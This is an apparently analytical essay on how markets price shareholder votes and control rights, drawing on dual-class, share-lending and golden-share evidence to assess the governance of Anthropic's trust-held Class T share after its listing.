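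Kalay and colleagues used option prices to estimate that voting rights in American companies were worth an average of 1.58 percent of the share price a year from 1996 to 2007. The value was higher around special meetings, mergers, hedge fund campaigns and votes that turned out to be close. This pattern is better evidence that investors pay for votes than the average is, because votes matter most at these times and small errors in option prices could distort the average.

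The 1.58 percent covers only one year of voting, while the price of a voting share includes the value of every future vote. If the same benefit came every year forever and investors discounted it at 10 percent, it would be worth 1.58 / 0.10, or 15.8 percent of the share price. That is close to the estimates from studies of dual-class companies, although the result depends heavily on the discount rate.

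Karakas and Mohseni (2021), in *Staggered Boards and the Value of Voting Rights*, used the option method and found a higher voting premium at companies with staggered boards. The premium fell after court rulings that made staggered boards less effective. They interpret this to mean that managers who are hard to remove take more private benefits. On that view, a high price for votes can be a sign of bad governance, so a mission-bound holder shouldn't treat it as a measure of its own success.

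### Borrowed votes

Investors can also get votes by borrowing shares instead of buying them. To vote at an American company's meeting, an investor must own the stock on a record date, usually some weeks earlier. Someone who borrows shares over that date becomes their legal owner and gets the vote, while the lender keeps the exposure to the share price. The extra fee for borrowing on the record date is therefore the price of the vote alone.

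Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007), in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, used a year of loans by a large American custodian bank, a firm that holds securities for institutions, from November 1998 to October 1999. Borrowers leave cash as collateral and receive interest on it, so a stock that is expensive to borrow pays them a lower rate. The price of a vote is

cost of borrowing on the record date − average cost on the surrounding days

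Across 6,764 record dates, lending rose from 0.22 percent of a company's shares to 0.275 percent on the date itself, clearly because borrowers wanted the votes. But in the 2,318 cases where the researchers could compare prices, the annual cost of borrowing rose by only 0.0064 percentage points. That adds less than 30 cents to the cost of borrowing $1 million of stock for a day.

Christoffersen and colleagues' explanation is that many shareholders want what is best for the company but don't know which way to vote, so they are content to let a better-informed investor vote instead. The pattern of lending gives this some support. Vote trading was heavier at companies whose shares had wide gaps between buying and selling prices, a common sign that some traders know more than others. It was also heavier at companies that had performed badly, especially when the vote was close.

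Another, simpler explanation is that a shareholder with a thousandth of a percent of the votes will almost never decide the outcome, and so gives up almost nothing by lending. If thousands of shareholders are in that position, a borrower can collect many votes for almost no money, even if the decision matters enormously to everyone. Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess found in their work on share lending that large institutions do value their votes and use them to influence how companies are run. The average borrowed vote can still have a price of zero, because institutions that care about a vote can choose not to lend their shares.

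The reasons borrowed votes are cheap do not apply to the single Class T share, because no one can borrow it on an exchange and its holder always decides who fills the board seats assigned to it.

### Price drops after the record date

When the record date passes, a new buyer gets the same share as before but without a vote at the coming meeting. If that vote had any value, the share price should fall:

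price of a vote = price before the record date − price after it

Researchers have to remove general market movements to measure how far the share price falls. Fos and Holderness (*The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders*, 2023) did this for 101,141 record dates from 1996 to 2018 and found an average fall of 9 basis points over three days, or 9 cents on a $100 share. The fall was 8 cents for routine meetings, 36 cents for mergers, special meetings, contested board elections and shareholder proposals combined, and 66 cents for shareholder proposals alone.

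A far larger case came in 2015, when the investor Nelson Peltz sought seats on the board of the chemical company DuPont and lost with 46 percent of the votes cast. Any one of the three largest shareholders could have put him on the board by voting differently. Adjusted for the market, DuPont's shares fell 5.5 percent the day before the record date and another 2.8 percent on the record date. Merrill Lynch downgraded the stock on the first of those days, which probably caused some of that day's fall.

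The average is small partly because most meetings are routine, and partly because the measure covers only one meeting. Investors often don't know that they are trading a vote, since companies announced the record date after it had passed in 91 percent of cases. But even an important decision may not move the price. Fos and Holderness give the example of a company with three long-term shareholders who own 25.1 percent each. Any two of them can decide every vote, so an extra vote bought on the market has no value, although the three large shareholders' own votes could be very valuable.

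### Forty studies side by side

Levit and colleagues collected the results of 40 studies covering the years 1940 to 2018. Some studies used more than one method. The averages below are percentages of the share price. For block sales, the figure is the premium per share, before multiplying by the size of the block.

| Method | What the price covers | Average | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
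| Voting and non-voting shares | One more vote, at all future meetings | 22.68% | 23 |
| Block sales | A whole block, compared with the market price of voting shares | 20.27% | 6 |
| Takeover offers for dual-class companies | A whole block, compared with the price of non-voting shares | 42.16% | 5 |
| Options | One more vote, for the life of the options | 0.20% | 5 |
| Share lending | One borrowed vote, at one meeting | 0.02% | 3 |
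| Record dates | One more vote, at one meeting | 0.75% | 2 |

The first three averages are roughly consistent with each other. A takeover bidder pays both the gap between a non-voting share and a voting share, and the gap between a voting share on the market and a share in a controlling block. Together these gaps come to 42.95 percent, close to the 42.16 percent that bidders paid. The studies cover different companies and countries, so the match may be luck, but it suggests that the market premium for voting shares leaves out a large part of what a controlling buyer will pay.

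### Why the price of one vote can mislead

Levit and colleagues built a model to explain when voting shares cost more than non-voting shares. It has no takeovers, and nobody owns a majority. One large shareholder, the blockholder, owns a fraction α of the shares, and many small shareholders own the rest. The shareholders are about to vote on one proposal.

1. Each shareholder values a share at v = v₀ + (θ + b)d. Here d is 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails, and θ is +1 if the proposal is good for the company and −1 if it is bad. Nobody knows θ yet. The term b is the shareholder's own leaning for or against the proposal.
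2. They trade. Small shareholders take the price as given, but the blockholder knows that its own purchases will affect it.
3. News arrives about the proposal, and everyone updates their estimate of θ to q. A shareholder votes yes if b + q is at least zero.
4. The proposal passes if enough shares vote yes. The result always matches the vote of one particular shareholder, whom the model calls the median voter.

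The blockholder can move the median voter closer to its own view by buying shares. It gains votes directly, and it buys most heavily from the shareholders who disagree with it most, since they put the lowest value on shares in a company that is moving toward the blockholder's view. This leaves other voters who agree with it more.

The blockholder stops buying when the next share is no longer worth its cost. At that point, the voting premium is

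VP = k × M × [(α + y) × G − y × R]

M is how far one more share moves the median voter, and y is the number of shares the blockholder has bought. G is how much a small move of the median voter raises each share's value to the blockholder, and R is how much the same move raises the market price. The constant k depends on trading costs and is one half in the simplest case.

Suppose the blockholder started with 5 shares and has bought 10 more. If its influence makes each share worth $1 more to itself and $1 less to everyone else, the bracketed term is 15 × 1 − 10 × (−1), or $25. The premium is positive because influence raises the value of the blockholder's stake and lets it buy shares for less from shareholders who dislike the company's direction.

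The premium turns negative if the other shareholders benefit more from the blockholder's influence than the blockholder does. This can happen when the blockholder mildly opposes a proposal that a minority of small shareholders detest. That minority can make the average small shareholder more opposed than the blockholder, even though the median voter is less opposed than either. If the blockholder's purchases make each share worth $1 more to itself but raise the market price by $3, the bracket becomes 15 × 1 − 10 × 3, or −$15. Small shareholders gain from the blockholder's influence without paying for it, and the blockholder has to pay them more for their shares. It then buys fewer shares than it would if the shares had no votes, and voting shares trade at a discount.

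Of the 40 studies, 27 found a negative premium at some companies. Researchers had usually attributed this to voting shares being harder to trade. The model gives a reason why voting shares might be harder to trade, but the studies were not designed to test that reason against other explanations.

The premium is zero when M is zero, which happens once the blockholder has bought enough shares to become the median voter. The result then always matches its own vote, so another share would give it no more influence, even though control of the company may matter a great deal.

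The market price therefore reflects the value of one more vote, not the total value of all the votes. Suppose a buyer needs 30 votes to win, and values the first ten at $5 each, the next ten at $3 each and the last ten at $1 each. The 30 votes are worth $90 to the buyer in total, but a thirty-first is worth nothing. If the market price reflects the value of that thirty-first vote, the voting premium is zero.

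A low premium doesn't show that shareholders have the same interests, either. If the small shareholders all want the same thing, a blockholder without a majority can't change what the median voter wants by buying some of them out. The premium is then zero even if the blockholder would strip the company's assets given the chance.

Board seats can work in the same way. Lantern's bidder, who would pay up to $200 for the special share, needs only one of the share's four seats for a majority. If the seats were sold separately, the first would be worth up to $200 to the bidder and the other three close to nothing, so the price of the last seat would greatly understate the price of control.

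Once Anthropic is listed, researchers will be able to estimate the price of a Class A vote from record dates and share loans, and from synthetic shares if exchanges trade options on Class A. I expect them to find a voting premium near zero. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so one more Class A vote can change the result only when they fail to reach a majority among themselves. A premium near zero would be a fair price for a Class A vote, but it wouldn't show what a buyer would pay for the right to choose four of the seven directors.

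## What do dual-class companies show about the cost of separating votes from ownership?

The founders' control of Anthropic could still hurt public shareholders by leading to worse decisions, even if a Class A vote turns out to have almost no market value. Dual-class companies are the best place to look for that harm. Hundreds of them have given one group a much larger share of the votes than of the profits, and economists have tracked their value, spending and share prices.

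### Why a small stake could lead to bad decisions

Researchers measure the gap between a controller's votes and profits in two ways:

wedge = share of votes − share of profits

ratio = share of votes / share of profits

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a research review by Adams and Ferreira (2026), reports that Elon Musk had about 42 percent of the claim on profits and more than 80 percent of the votes when SpaceX went public in June 2026. The wedge between his share of the votes and his share of the profits was therefore at least 38 percentage points, and the ratio of the two was at least 1.9.

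The gap matters because controllers bear only part of the losses they cause. Suppose a controller owns a fraction α of the company and can gain G personally by doing something that costs the company L. The controller comes out ahead whenever

G > α × L

A controller with half the shares would accept a company loss of up to $2 for each dollar of personal gain. With a tenth of the shares, the limit is $10, and with a hundredth, it is $100. This is the basic reason Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, expect the costs of control to escalate as the controller's stake shrinks.

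Anthropic's founders own roughly a tenth of the company, so their limit is about $10. If they give away 80 percent of their equity, as they have pledged, the limit rises to about $50. Lichtenberg notes that each founder could keep a say over the Class F vote after giving away 98 percent, which would put the limit near $500. The formula probably exaggerates the danger, because founders who give their shares to charity may still care about their value. It also leaves out lawsuits and reputation.

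Lawsuits may restrain controlling shareholders less than they used to. SB21, a 2025 Delaware law, protects more deals with these shareholders from challenge. Bebchuk and Kastiel argued on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance that the law will let controlling shareholders sell down their stakes without losing votes. Other shareholders blocked one such plan in 2017 by suing.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made a different argument in 1988, that separating votes from profits can let a worse manager win control. Suppose one bidder for a company would make all the shares worth $1,000 and take $10 in private benefits, while another would make them worth only $900 but take $80. If every share has a vote and a bidder must buy them all, the first can pay up to $1,010 and the second up to $980, so the better manager wins. If instead all the votes are in a class with a tenth of the profits,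 the first can pay $100 + $10 = $110 for that class and the second can pay $90 + $80 = $170, so the worse manager wins.

If the voting class had no claim on profits, the bids would be $10 and $80. The contest would depend only on private benefits, unless a bidder also owned ordinary shares. By this logic, an auction of Class T would tend to select whoever expected the largest gains from running Anthropic that other shareholders would not share.

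Some newer theory suggests instead that separating votes from ownership can make it easier to replace a controller. Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), whose model Adams and Ferreira describe, start from the fact that a controller usually knows more about the company than a buyer does. When control comes with a large block of shares, the controller can use that knowledge to hold out for a higher price, and a sale that would benefit both sides may fail. When control comes with fewer shares, the two sides have less to bargain over. Easier replacement helps investors who want better managers, but it is a problem for anyone relying on a safety body to remain in control.

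### What happened to value, pay and acquisitions

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, the companies' directors and officers held about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the claim on profits. Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts, was higher when these insiders had a larger claim on profits and lower when they had more of the votes.

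This could mean that votes without ownership damage companies, or that certain kinds of company both have low values and attract founders who want extra votes. Gompers and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using characteristics that predict a dual-class structure, such as having a person's name in the company name. The effect of votes then almost disappeared, while the effect of owning profits mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this method works, because a company named after a person often has a founder or family in charge, which can affect its value directly.

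Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) used the same list in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* to look for decisions that might lower a company's value. Insiders in their main sample had 66.8 percent of the votes and 39.4 percent of the profits. The table gives the estimated change when the ratio of votes to profits rises by one standard deviation (about 1.5 to 2, depending on the sample).

| Outcome | Sample | Estimated change |
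|---|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of company cash | 503 companies | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's yearly pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million higher |
| Five-day share return around an acquisition announcement | 410 acquisitions by 189 companies | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Chance that this return is negative | 410 acquisitions by 189 companies | 6.3 percentage points higher |

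The pay result is large relative to the average chief executive's pay in the sample, which was $3.54 million. The result for cash is statistically weaker. The average acquisition raised the buyer's share price by 1.4 percent, so most of these controllers were not seriously damaging their companies. The clearest sign that they could ignore other investors comes from the acquisitions with the worst share-price reactions. Companies with the lowest ratios had a 9.3 percent predicted chance of withdrawing such a deal, compared with 0.6 percent for companies with the highest ratios.

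Adams and Ferreira point out that the ratio of insiders' votes to their share of profits can change even when their votes don't. If insiders with 60 percent of the votes cut their stake from 40 to 20 percent of the profits, the ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3. Masulis and colleagues never enter votes and profit shares as separate variables, so their results may reflect how little insiders own rather than how much they control. Together with the results that held up in the work of Gompers and colleagues, this suggests that a controller's small stake is a more reliable warning sign than a large share of the votes.

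The two research teams also disagree about what controllers do wrong. In an earlier working paper, *Incentives vs. Control* (2004), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that sales growth and spending on equipment, research and advertising were lower where insiders had more votes, at least up to a point. They concluded that secure managers invest too little, whereas Masulis and colleagues describe managers who expand their companies for their own benefit. Both could be right if secure managers invest less overall and choose worse projects, but neither study tests that combination.

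A company's performance can improve when insiders reduce their stake. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 mature American companies that switched from one share class to two between 1978 and 1998. Where insiders then sold at least 2 percent of the equity, profitability and investment rose relative to the industry. They argue that owners with most of their wealth in one company avoid risks that other investors would accept, and that selling some shares makes them more willing to take those risks. The public does not always want an AI developer to take more risks.

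### Why age changes the answer

Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) followed 2,622 companies that went public in the United States between 1990 and 1998, of which 253 were dual-class. Shares in the dual-class companies sold for less relative to earnings than shares in the other companies, both at the listing and in each of the next five years.

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for young companies. They matched 563 dual-class listings from 1980 to 2019 with single-class listings of similar size, profitability and industry. At the end of the first year, the dual-class companies averaged a q of 3.20, against 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14 percent. The premium lasted until the sixth year after listing and became a discount from the seventh.

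Kim and Michaely (2019) found the same pattern in data from 1971 to 2015. Young dual-class companies traded at a premium, but as they aged, their value, profit margins and innovation declined compared with those of single-class companies. Adams and Ferreira put the early premium at about 9 percent. They also report that shares in young companies rose by about 3.5 percent when the company announced a second class of shares, while shares in mature companies fell. When companies announced that they would merge their share classes, shares in mature companies rose by 4.4 percent and those in young ones barely moved.

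The usual explanation is that a founder's knowledge and judgment matter most early on, when outsiders can't tell a good long-term project from a bad one. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) describes this as a trade-off in which control goes to founders whose investment in the company drives its value, but separating control from ownership raises the cost of conflicts with other shareholders.

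Much of the disagreement with the older studies probably comes from the companies they covered. Family businesses and media groups dominated the dual-class list in the late 1990s, and founder-led technology companies came to dominate it later. Many of the new dual-class companies of the 1990s were spun off from a parent company. In the study by Cremers and colleagues, only dual-class companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early premium.

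The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44 to 34 percent, and the gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. Anthropic's founders would widen their own gap in the same way by giving away their shares, but the trust can't because its equity stake is always zero.

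### What Ritter's returns measure

Dual-class listings have become much more common. Of the 90 operating companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 37 had dual-class shares, or 41 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent since 1980 (Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*). Among technology companies, 15 of 31 had them.

Ritter also measures returns over the three years from the end of the first trading day, or until the company leaves the exchange, if sooner. The last column compares each company with established companies of similar size and valuation.

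| Listings, 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Returns don't measure the cost of a share structure if investors allow for it when they buy, so these figures are weaker evidence for founders' control than they seem, even in technology. Suppose a company would be worth $100 with equal votes, but investors pay only $90 because they distrust the controller. If its value then grows at the normal rate, they earn a normal return, even though the structure has cost the original owners $10. Smart and colleagues found low prices at listing followed by ordinary returns, which fits this account. Gompers and colleagues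 also found no reliable extra returns.

Ritter's technology figures therefore mean that investors underestimated those companies or earned a reward for taking more risk. Three years is also too short to reach the point at which Cremers and colleagues found a discount, and a few enormous winners can raise an average. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* used medians, which such winners barely affect. It compared 30 companies whose insiders had more votes than ownership with 30 single-class companies, and the typical company in the first group lagged the market by more than the typical company in the second. The samples are small, but the contrast with Ritter's averages is a reason not to expect the next founder-controlled company to do well just because Google did.

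The identity of the controller may matter more than the share structure. Reeb (2025) compared yearly returns, adjusted for industry, with those of single-class companies that had no controlling family. Dual-class family companies earned 3.4 percentage points more, and single-class family companies earned 1.9 points more. Dual-class companies without a controlling family earned 0.8 points more, which was not statistically significant. With a different adjustment for risk, that last figure rose to 3 points but was still not significant. The family advantage reversed when an industry was doing badly, so part of it may be compensation for risk.

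### Trustees who can't profit

None of these studies covers a controller like the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic calls "financially disinterested". In the formula above, G and α are both zero for a trustee. A trustee therefore gains nothing by taking money from the company, so the main reason to fear a small stake does not apply. Evidence on pay from Masulis and colleagues supports this. They found that the ratio had a stronger effect on the chief executive's pay when the chief executive belonged to the controlling group, as one would expect if controllers overpay themselves.

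However, α × L is also zero, so trustees lose no money when they make a mistake. Suppose the trust's directors delay a product for a year because of a risk that turns out not to exist, and the company loses $10 billion. Shareholders with a tenth of the company lose $1 billion, while the trustees lose nothing. If the directors instead approved a product that caused a disaster, the trustees would lose only what they suffered along with everyone else.

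Even a trustee who isn't greedy may, with little at stake, read the papers less carefully, trust the executives too readily or avoid arguing with colleagues who will vote on whether to renew the trustee's one-year term. Executives could then be as secure as a dual-class founder, without much supervision from the people who formally control the board.

The most durable finding from the dual-class research is that companies are worth more when insiders own more of the profits. This counts against trustees, but I would be careful about applying it to them. The insiders Gompers and colleagues studied owned 40 percent of the profits on average, so the trust is far outside the range that produced the finding. Tobin's q also measures value to investors, so a trust that stopped a profitable product because it endangered the public would lower q even though it was set up to make such decisions.

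Giving trustees shares would not solve the problem. A trustee who owned 0.1 percent of Anthropic would lose about $10 million from the $10 billion delay, and would care more about whether it was necessary. But most of the harm from a dangerous release might fall on people who don't own the company, and the trustee would lose money only from harm that lowered the value of the shares. Owning shares would therefore make the trustee more reluctant to order delays, whether or not they were necessary.

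So the objection partly applies to the trust. Barring trustees from profiting removes their motive to exploit shareholders but doesn't reward good judgment. A buyer who paid for the trust's powers would have that motive again, and still wouldn't be rewarded for good judgment unless they also owned a large stake.

### What families received for giving up extra votes

In a reclassification, a company merges its share classes and sometimes pays the holders who lose their extra votes. Three cases show how different these deals can look depending on how they are measured.

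In 2010, Magna, the Canadian car-parts maker, paid its founder's family trust to give up control of the company. The trust owned 726,829 special shares, which made up about 0.6 percent of the equity but carried about 66 percent of the votes. Magna paid $300 million in cash and 9 million ordinary shares, together worth about $863 million. That was nearly $1,190 per special share, when an ordinary share cost about $62.50. The trust also got control of a joint venture in electric-car parts, so the full price was probably higher.

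Hubbell, an American maker of electrical equipment, had one class of shares with 20 votes each and another with one vote each. In 2015 it merged them and paid $28 in cash for each 20-vote share, about $201 million in total. Constellation Brands, which sells Corona beer in the United States, did the same in 2022. The Sands family and the other holders of its ten-vote shares got one ordinary share and $64.64 in cash for each. The cash came to about $1.5 billion. The family's share of the vote fell from nearly 60 percent to about 20 percent.

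The percentages of company value below use market prices from around the time of each announcement and are approximate.

| Company | Extra payment | Premium per special share | Payment as a share of company value | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magna, 2010 | About $818 million, after subtracting the special shares' value as ordinary stock | About 1,800% | About 12% | About three-quarters of the votes cast by unconnected ordinary shareholders, then an Ontario court |
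| Hubbell, 2015 | $201 million | About 28% | About 3.5% | Both share classes, in separate votes |
| Constellation Brands, 2022 | $1.5 billion | 26.5% | About 3.3% | A committee of independent directors, then ordinary shareholders outside the family |

Magna's premium per share was more than 60 times Hubbell's, but its payment was only about three and a half times as large as a percentage of company value. As with block sales, the premium has to be multiplied by the fraction of the equity it applies to.

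At Constellation, the special class made up about 12.5 percent of the equity, so a 26.5 percent premium on it cost 3.3 percent of the company (0.125 × 26.5). At Magna, the special class was so small that even a modest payment for control would have meant an absurdly high premium per share. At $200 million for the same votes, a family would still have received about four times the price of an ordinary share for each of its shares.

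For Anthropic's Class T, the premium per share is meaningless because it depends on how many shares carry the trust's power. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion. If a buyer paid 3.3 percent of that for the trust's single share, the price would be about $37 billion, or 44 billion percent more than an $83 Class A share. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic merged every 1,000 shares of Class T into one in September 2026. Before then, the same payment would have been about $37 million a share for the same power.

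The payment as a share of company value is the better measure, but I would not treat 3 to 12 percent as a price range for the trust's powers. The sellers were mostly families and other investors who could keep the money, and the other shareholders in effect paid them through the company. Those shareholders would agree only if they expected the company to gain value. At Magna, they needed its value to rise by roughly 12 percent to break even. Magna's independent directors declined to recommend the deal, and the Ontario Securities Commission made the company give shareholders more information before they voted.

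Bargaining also affected the price. The Sands family first asked for 1.35 ordinary shares for each special one, a 35 percent premium, and the independent directors negotiated the premium down to 26.5 percent.

Larger samples show what the other shareholders gained, though not what they paid. In the study by Smart and colleagues, 37 young companies merged their classes within five years of listing, and their shares earned 5 to 6 percent more than expected around that time. This result and the 4.4 percent gain at mature companies suggest that payments of around 3 percent can leave ordinary shareholders better off. The gains are net of any payment that investors expected, so the total benefit may have been larger. But companies merge their classes when the controller is willing to sell at a price the others will accept, so these cases reveal little about controllers who refused.

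Shareholders with extra votes don't always get more money for their shares. About half of the 142 companies that Bauguess and colleagues studied had been taken over by 2004, and in every takeover shareholders of both classes received the same price per share.

Anthropic's trust also differs from these families in who would receive the power it gave up. When Constellation cancelled its special votes, power passed to many shareholders. If Anthropic paid the trust to cancel Class T, and the four board seats moved to the general vote, the founders would fill those seats with their 50.1 percent. The payment would come from all the shareholders, and it would give the founders the whole board.

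### The $83 test

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic closed the sale of 313,253,007 nonvoting Class N shares to seven technology companies at $83 each, the same price the public paid for Class A shares in its listing. If sophisticated buyers paid as much for shares without a vote, the vote would seem to be worth nothing.

However, *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the seven companies had agreed to spend $26 billion on Class N shares at whatever price the public offering set. Investors in the offering decided what a Class A share was worth, and the contracts applied the same price to Class N, so it was not a separate judgment of Class N's value. The price is still informative, because the partners could have demanded a discount for having no vote and evidently didn't get one. Even a 1 percent discount would have been worth $260 million to them.

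They had other reasons to accept. Google's $10 billion reduced the financing it had already promised Anthropic, as Zinner explains, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward an earlier commitment to buy stock. Broadcom bought $1 billion of shares and expects about $125 billion in rent from Anthropic over five years. A 10 percent discount would have saved Broadcom $100 million, less than a thousandth of that rent, so it had little reason to risk an argument over the price of a vote.

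The shares also differed in practical ways. Class N buyers received restricted stock, which they can't freely resell to the public right away, but they didn't have to sign the lock-up agreements that stop many early shareholders from selling after a listing. Anthropic paid its underwriters about 56 cents for each Class A share they sold and nothing on Class N, so it kept slightly more money from each share without votes. Any of these differences could hide a small voting premium. Because Class N generally becomes Class A on resale, the partners gave up the vote only while they held the shares.

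Comparing prices set on different dates can also suggest a voting premium that doesn't exist. On the day the partners completed their purchase at $83, Class A closed at $88.91, which is 7.1 percent higher. But people who bought Class A in the offering had also paid $83, so the difference was only the rise in the share price since then.

The equal price is therefore consistent with a Class A vote being worth almost nothing, as the founders' majority would suggest, but can't prove it. A better test would let the same buyers choose between the two classes at separately set prices and under the same resale rules. Even that test wouldn't measure the trust's effect, because whatever value investors think its directors add to or subtract from Anthropic is in both prices and cancels out in the difference between them.

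## What do golden shares and foundation-controlled companies show about control held for a purpose?

The buyers of votes and controlling blocks mostly wanted to make money. Governments, trusts and foundations have held control rights for other reasons, such as keeping an oil company in national hands or a news agency free of bias. Few of these rights had a cash price, but their history shows what companies gave up and what they got in return, how often the holders used their powers, and why some of those powers disappeared.

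### What Britain kept for a pound

ECGI (2026), a European network of corporate governance researchers, traces golden shares to the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, especially those of Margaret Thatcher's government. Britain sold its utilities, telephone network and defence companies to private investors but often kept a single share with special powers. By December 1987 it held such shares in 12 companies, including British Gas, Rolls-Royce and Jaguar, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

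A minister described the usual terms of British golden shares in Hansard (1996). No person or group acting together could hold more than 15 percent of the company, and the board could cancel the votes on any shares above that limit. Ordinary shareholders could not remove the limit without the government's written consent. Some golden shares also covered sales of important assets, total foreign ownership, or the nationality of the chief executive. None gave the government a general vote or any say in daily business. Lantern's special shareholder chooses most of the board, whereas the typical British golden share only stopped anyone else from taking control.

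The government could hand the golden share back at any time for a refund of its face value, usually £1. That price did not reflect what the veto was worth, and a bidder might have paid millions of times as much to have the veto removed.

Bidders sometimes took over companies in which the government held a golden share without paying the government for it. BP took over Britoil, an oil company, in 1988 after giving ministers assurances about Britoil's future in Scotland. The next year the government gave up its golden share in Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the company for about £1.6 billion. Ministers believed in open markets and had little wish to block either deal. A bidder valuing the veto would have had to estimate how likely ministers were to use it, as well as what it covered.

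### How an unused veto can break the law

European Union law restricts golden shares because governments may not hinder the movement of capital between member states without good reason. In three judgments on June 4, 2002, the European Court of Justice held that a veto, or a rule requiring official approval in advance, restricts investment to the extent that it hinders people from buying shares. The court did not require proof that a minister had ever refused a buyer. Investors who want a say in how a company is run may decide not to invest if a minister can later take that say away.

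Portugal lost its case because it limited foreign ownership of some privatised companies and required a minister's approval for stakes above 10 percent. France lost over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, where investors needed approval to hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the shares or votes. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing oil supplies during a crisis. But the rules did not tell investors on what grounds the minister would refuse, so the power was wider than that interest justified.

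The European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in its gas and pipeline companies, which let a minister oppose certain decisions about strategic assets if they threatened the country's energy policy. The companies did not need permission in advance, and the minister had to act within strict deadlines and give reasons that a court could review.

The British case concerned BAA, which owned the country's largest airports. BAA needed the government's consent to dissolve or to dispose of an airport, and no one could own more than 15 percent of its voting shares. Britain told the European Court of Justice that it did not wish to justify these rules on public interest grounds, and argued that they did not restrict the movement of capital. It lost in May 2003 and changed the arrangements in July 2004, and the European Commission then closed the case, according to European Sources Online.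 Law Gazette's *Golden shares* says the judgment found the standard practice of keeping a golden share contrary to EU law. That is a little too broad, since Belgium had kept its own by limiting when ministers could intervene.

In 2007 the court applied similar reasoning to a special law on Volkswagen. The law capped each shareholder at 20 percent of the votes, however many shares they owned, and required a majority of more than 80 percent for important decisions, where German companies normally need 75 percent. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent of Volkswagen, so it could block those decisions alone. Germany pointed out that investors across Europe were already buying the company's shares, but the court replied that the law could still deter investors who wanted influence. The court also rejected the right of the federal and state governments to appoint directors regardless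 of the size of their stakes.

Germany dropped the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80 percent rule. In 2013 the court allowed this, reading its earlier judgment as a ruling against the combination of the cap and the 80 percent rule. Lower Saxony therefore still has its veto.

These cases don't threaten Anthropic's Class T, because they concern powers that governments created for themselves. But the court's reasoning suggests that telling investors in advance what would trigger a safety veto could lower its cost to them. A company could then estimate how often a failed safety test would delay its products, and might pay much less to remove a predictable veto than an unpredictable one.

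### What golden shares did to company value

BAA's shares gained less than 2 percent when the court struck down the golden share, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. The ruling also put golden shares at 24 other British companies in doubt. A small rise might mean that the veto cost investors little, or that they had already expected the government to lose. If p is the probability they gave to that result, then

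rise in share price = (1 − p) × full cost of the golden share

With a 2 percent rise and p at 75 percent, the full cost would be 2 / 0.25, or 8 percent of the share price. Investors also had to guess whether anyone would bid for BAA. A Spanish-led group bought it three years later for about £10 billion.

Broader evidence is scarce. In its review *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies*, the economics consultancy Oxera found one study that directly examined how golden shares affect performance. The results fit the view that golden shares do harm when the state keeps some control and investors can't tell how the state will use it. Oxera also reports that companies generally became more productive and more valuable after privatisation, so a company with a golden share could improve and still do worse than it would have without one.

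The economists Bortolotti and Faccio studied 141 privatised companies in developed countries. At the end of 2000, governments still controlled 62.4 percent of them through large stakes or golden shares. Countries with a British legal tradition tended to use golden shares, while countries such as France and Germany tended to keep stakes. A simple comparison of the two methods would therefore also reflect differences between countries, including how well the law protects investors.

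A government without a golden share can buy votes on the market instead. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 percent to almost 20 percent, according to R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets. It used the extra votes to defeat a board-backed proposal to keep one vote per share, which secured double votes for long-term holders like itself. France bought ordinary stock, although R Street calls this a golden share. Because France could resell the shares, the true cost of the votes was the risk of a fall in the share price plus whatever else the money could have earned, not the full $1.3 billion.

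### The president's share in US Steel

In January 2025 President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying US Steel on national security grounds. President Trump reopened the case and approved the purchase in June, on condition that US Steel issue a golden share to the American government. This was apparently the first perpetual golden share required by a foreign investment review, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025).

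The government received one share of Class G preferred stock. News reports that the law firm Cravath summarised described it as carrying no economic benefit and as impossible to sell or transfer. Its holder appoints one director, and the company needs the consent of the president or a chosen official to:

- reduce the investments it promised
- change its name or headquarters
- move its legal home, production or jobs out of the United States
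- make significant acquisitions of competing American businesses
- take certain decisions on closing or idling American plants, on trade and labour, and on buying supplies abroad.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the promised investments at $14 billion (Fortune, 2025). The agreement is not public, so outsiders rely on summaries and can't check the exceptions. This matters most for plant closures, where the veto covers only "certain decisions".

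The government paid no cash for these powers but got them in exchange for approving a takeover worth about $15 billion. Nippon had wanted the powers to end after three or four years, as The Daily Upside reports, but officials insisted that they last forever. Nippon evidently thought the deal was worth more than the expected cost of the veto and its other promises. This sets an upper limit on what it thought the veto would cost, but nobody outside the company knows that limit.

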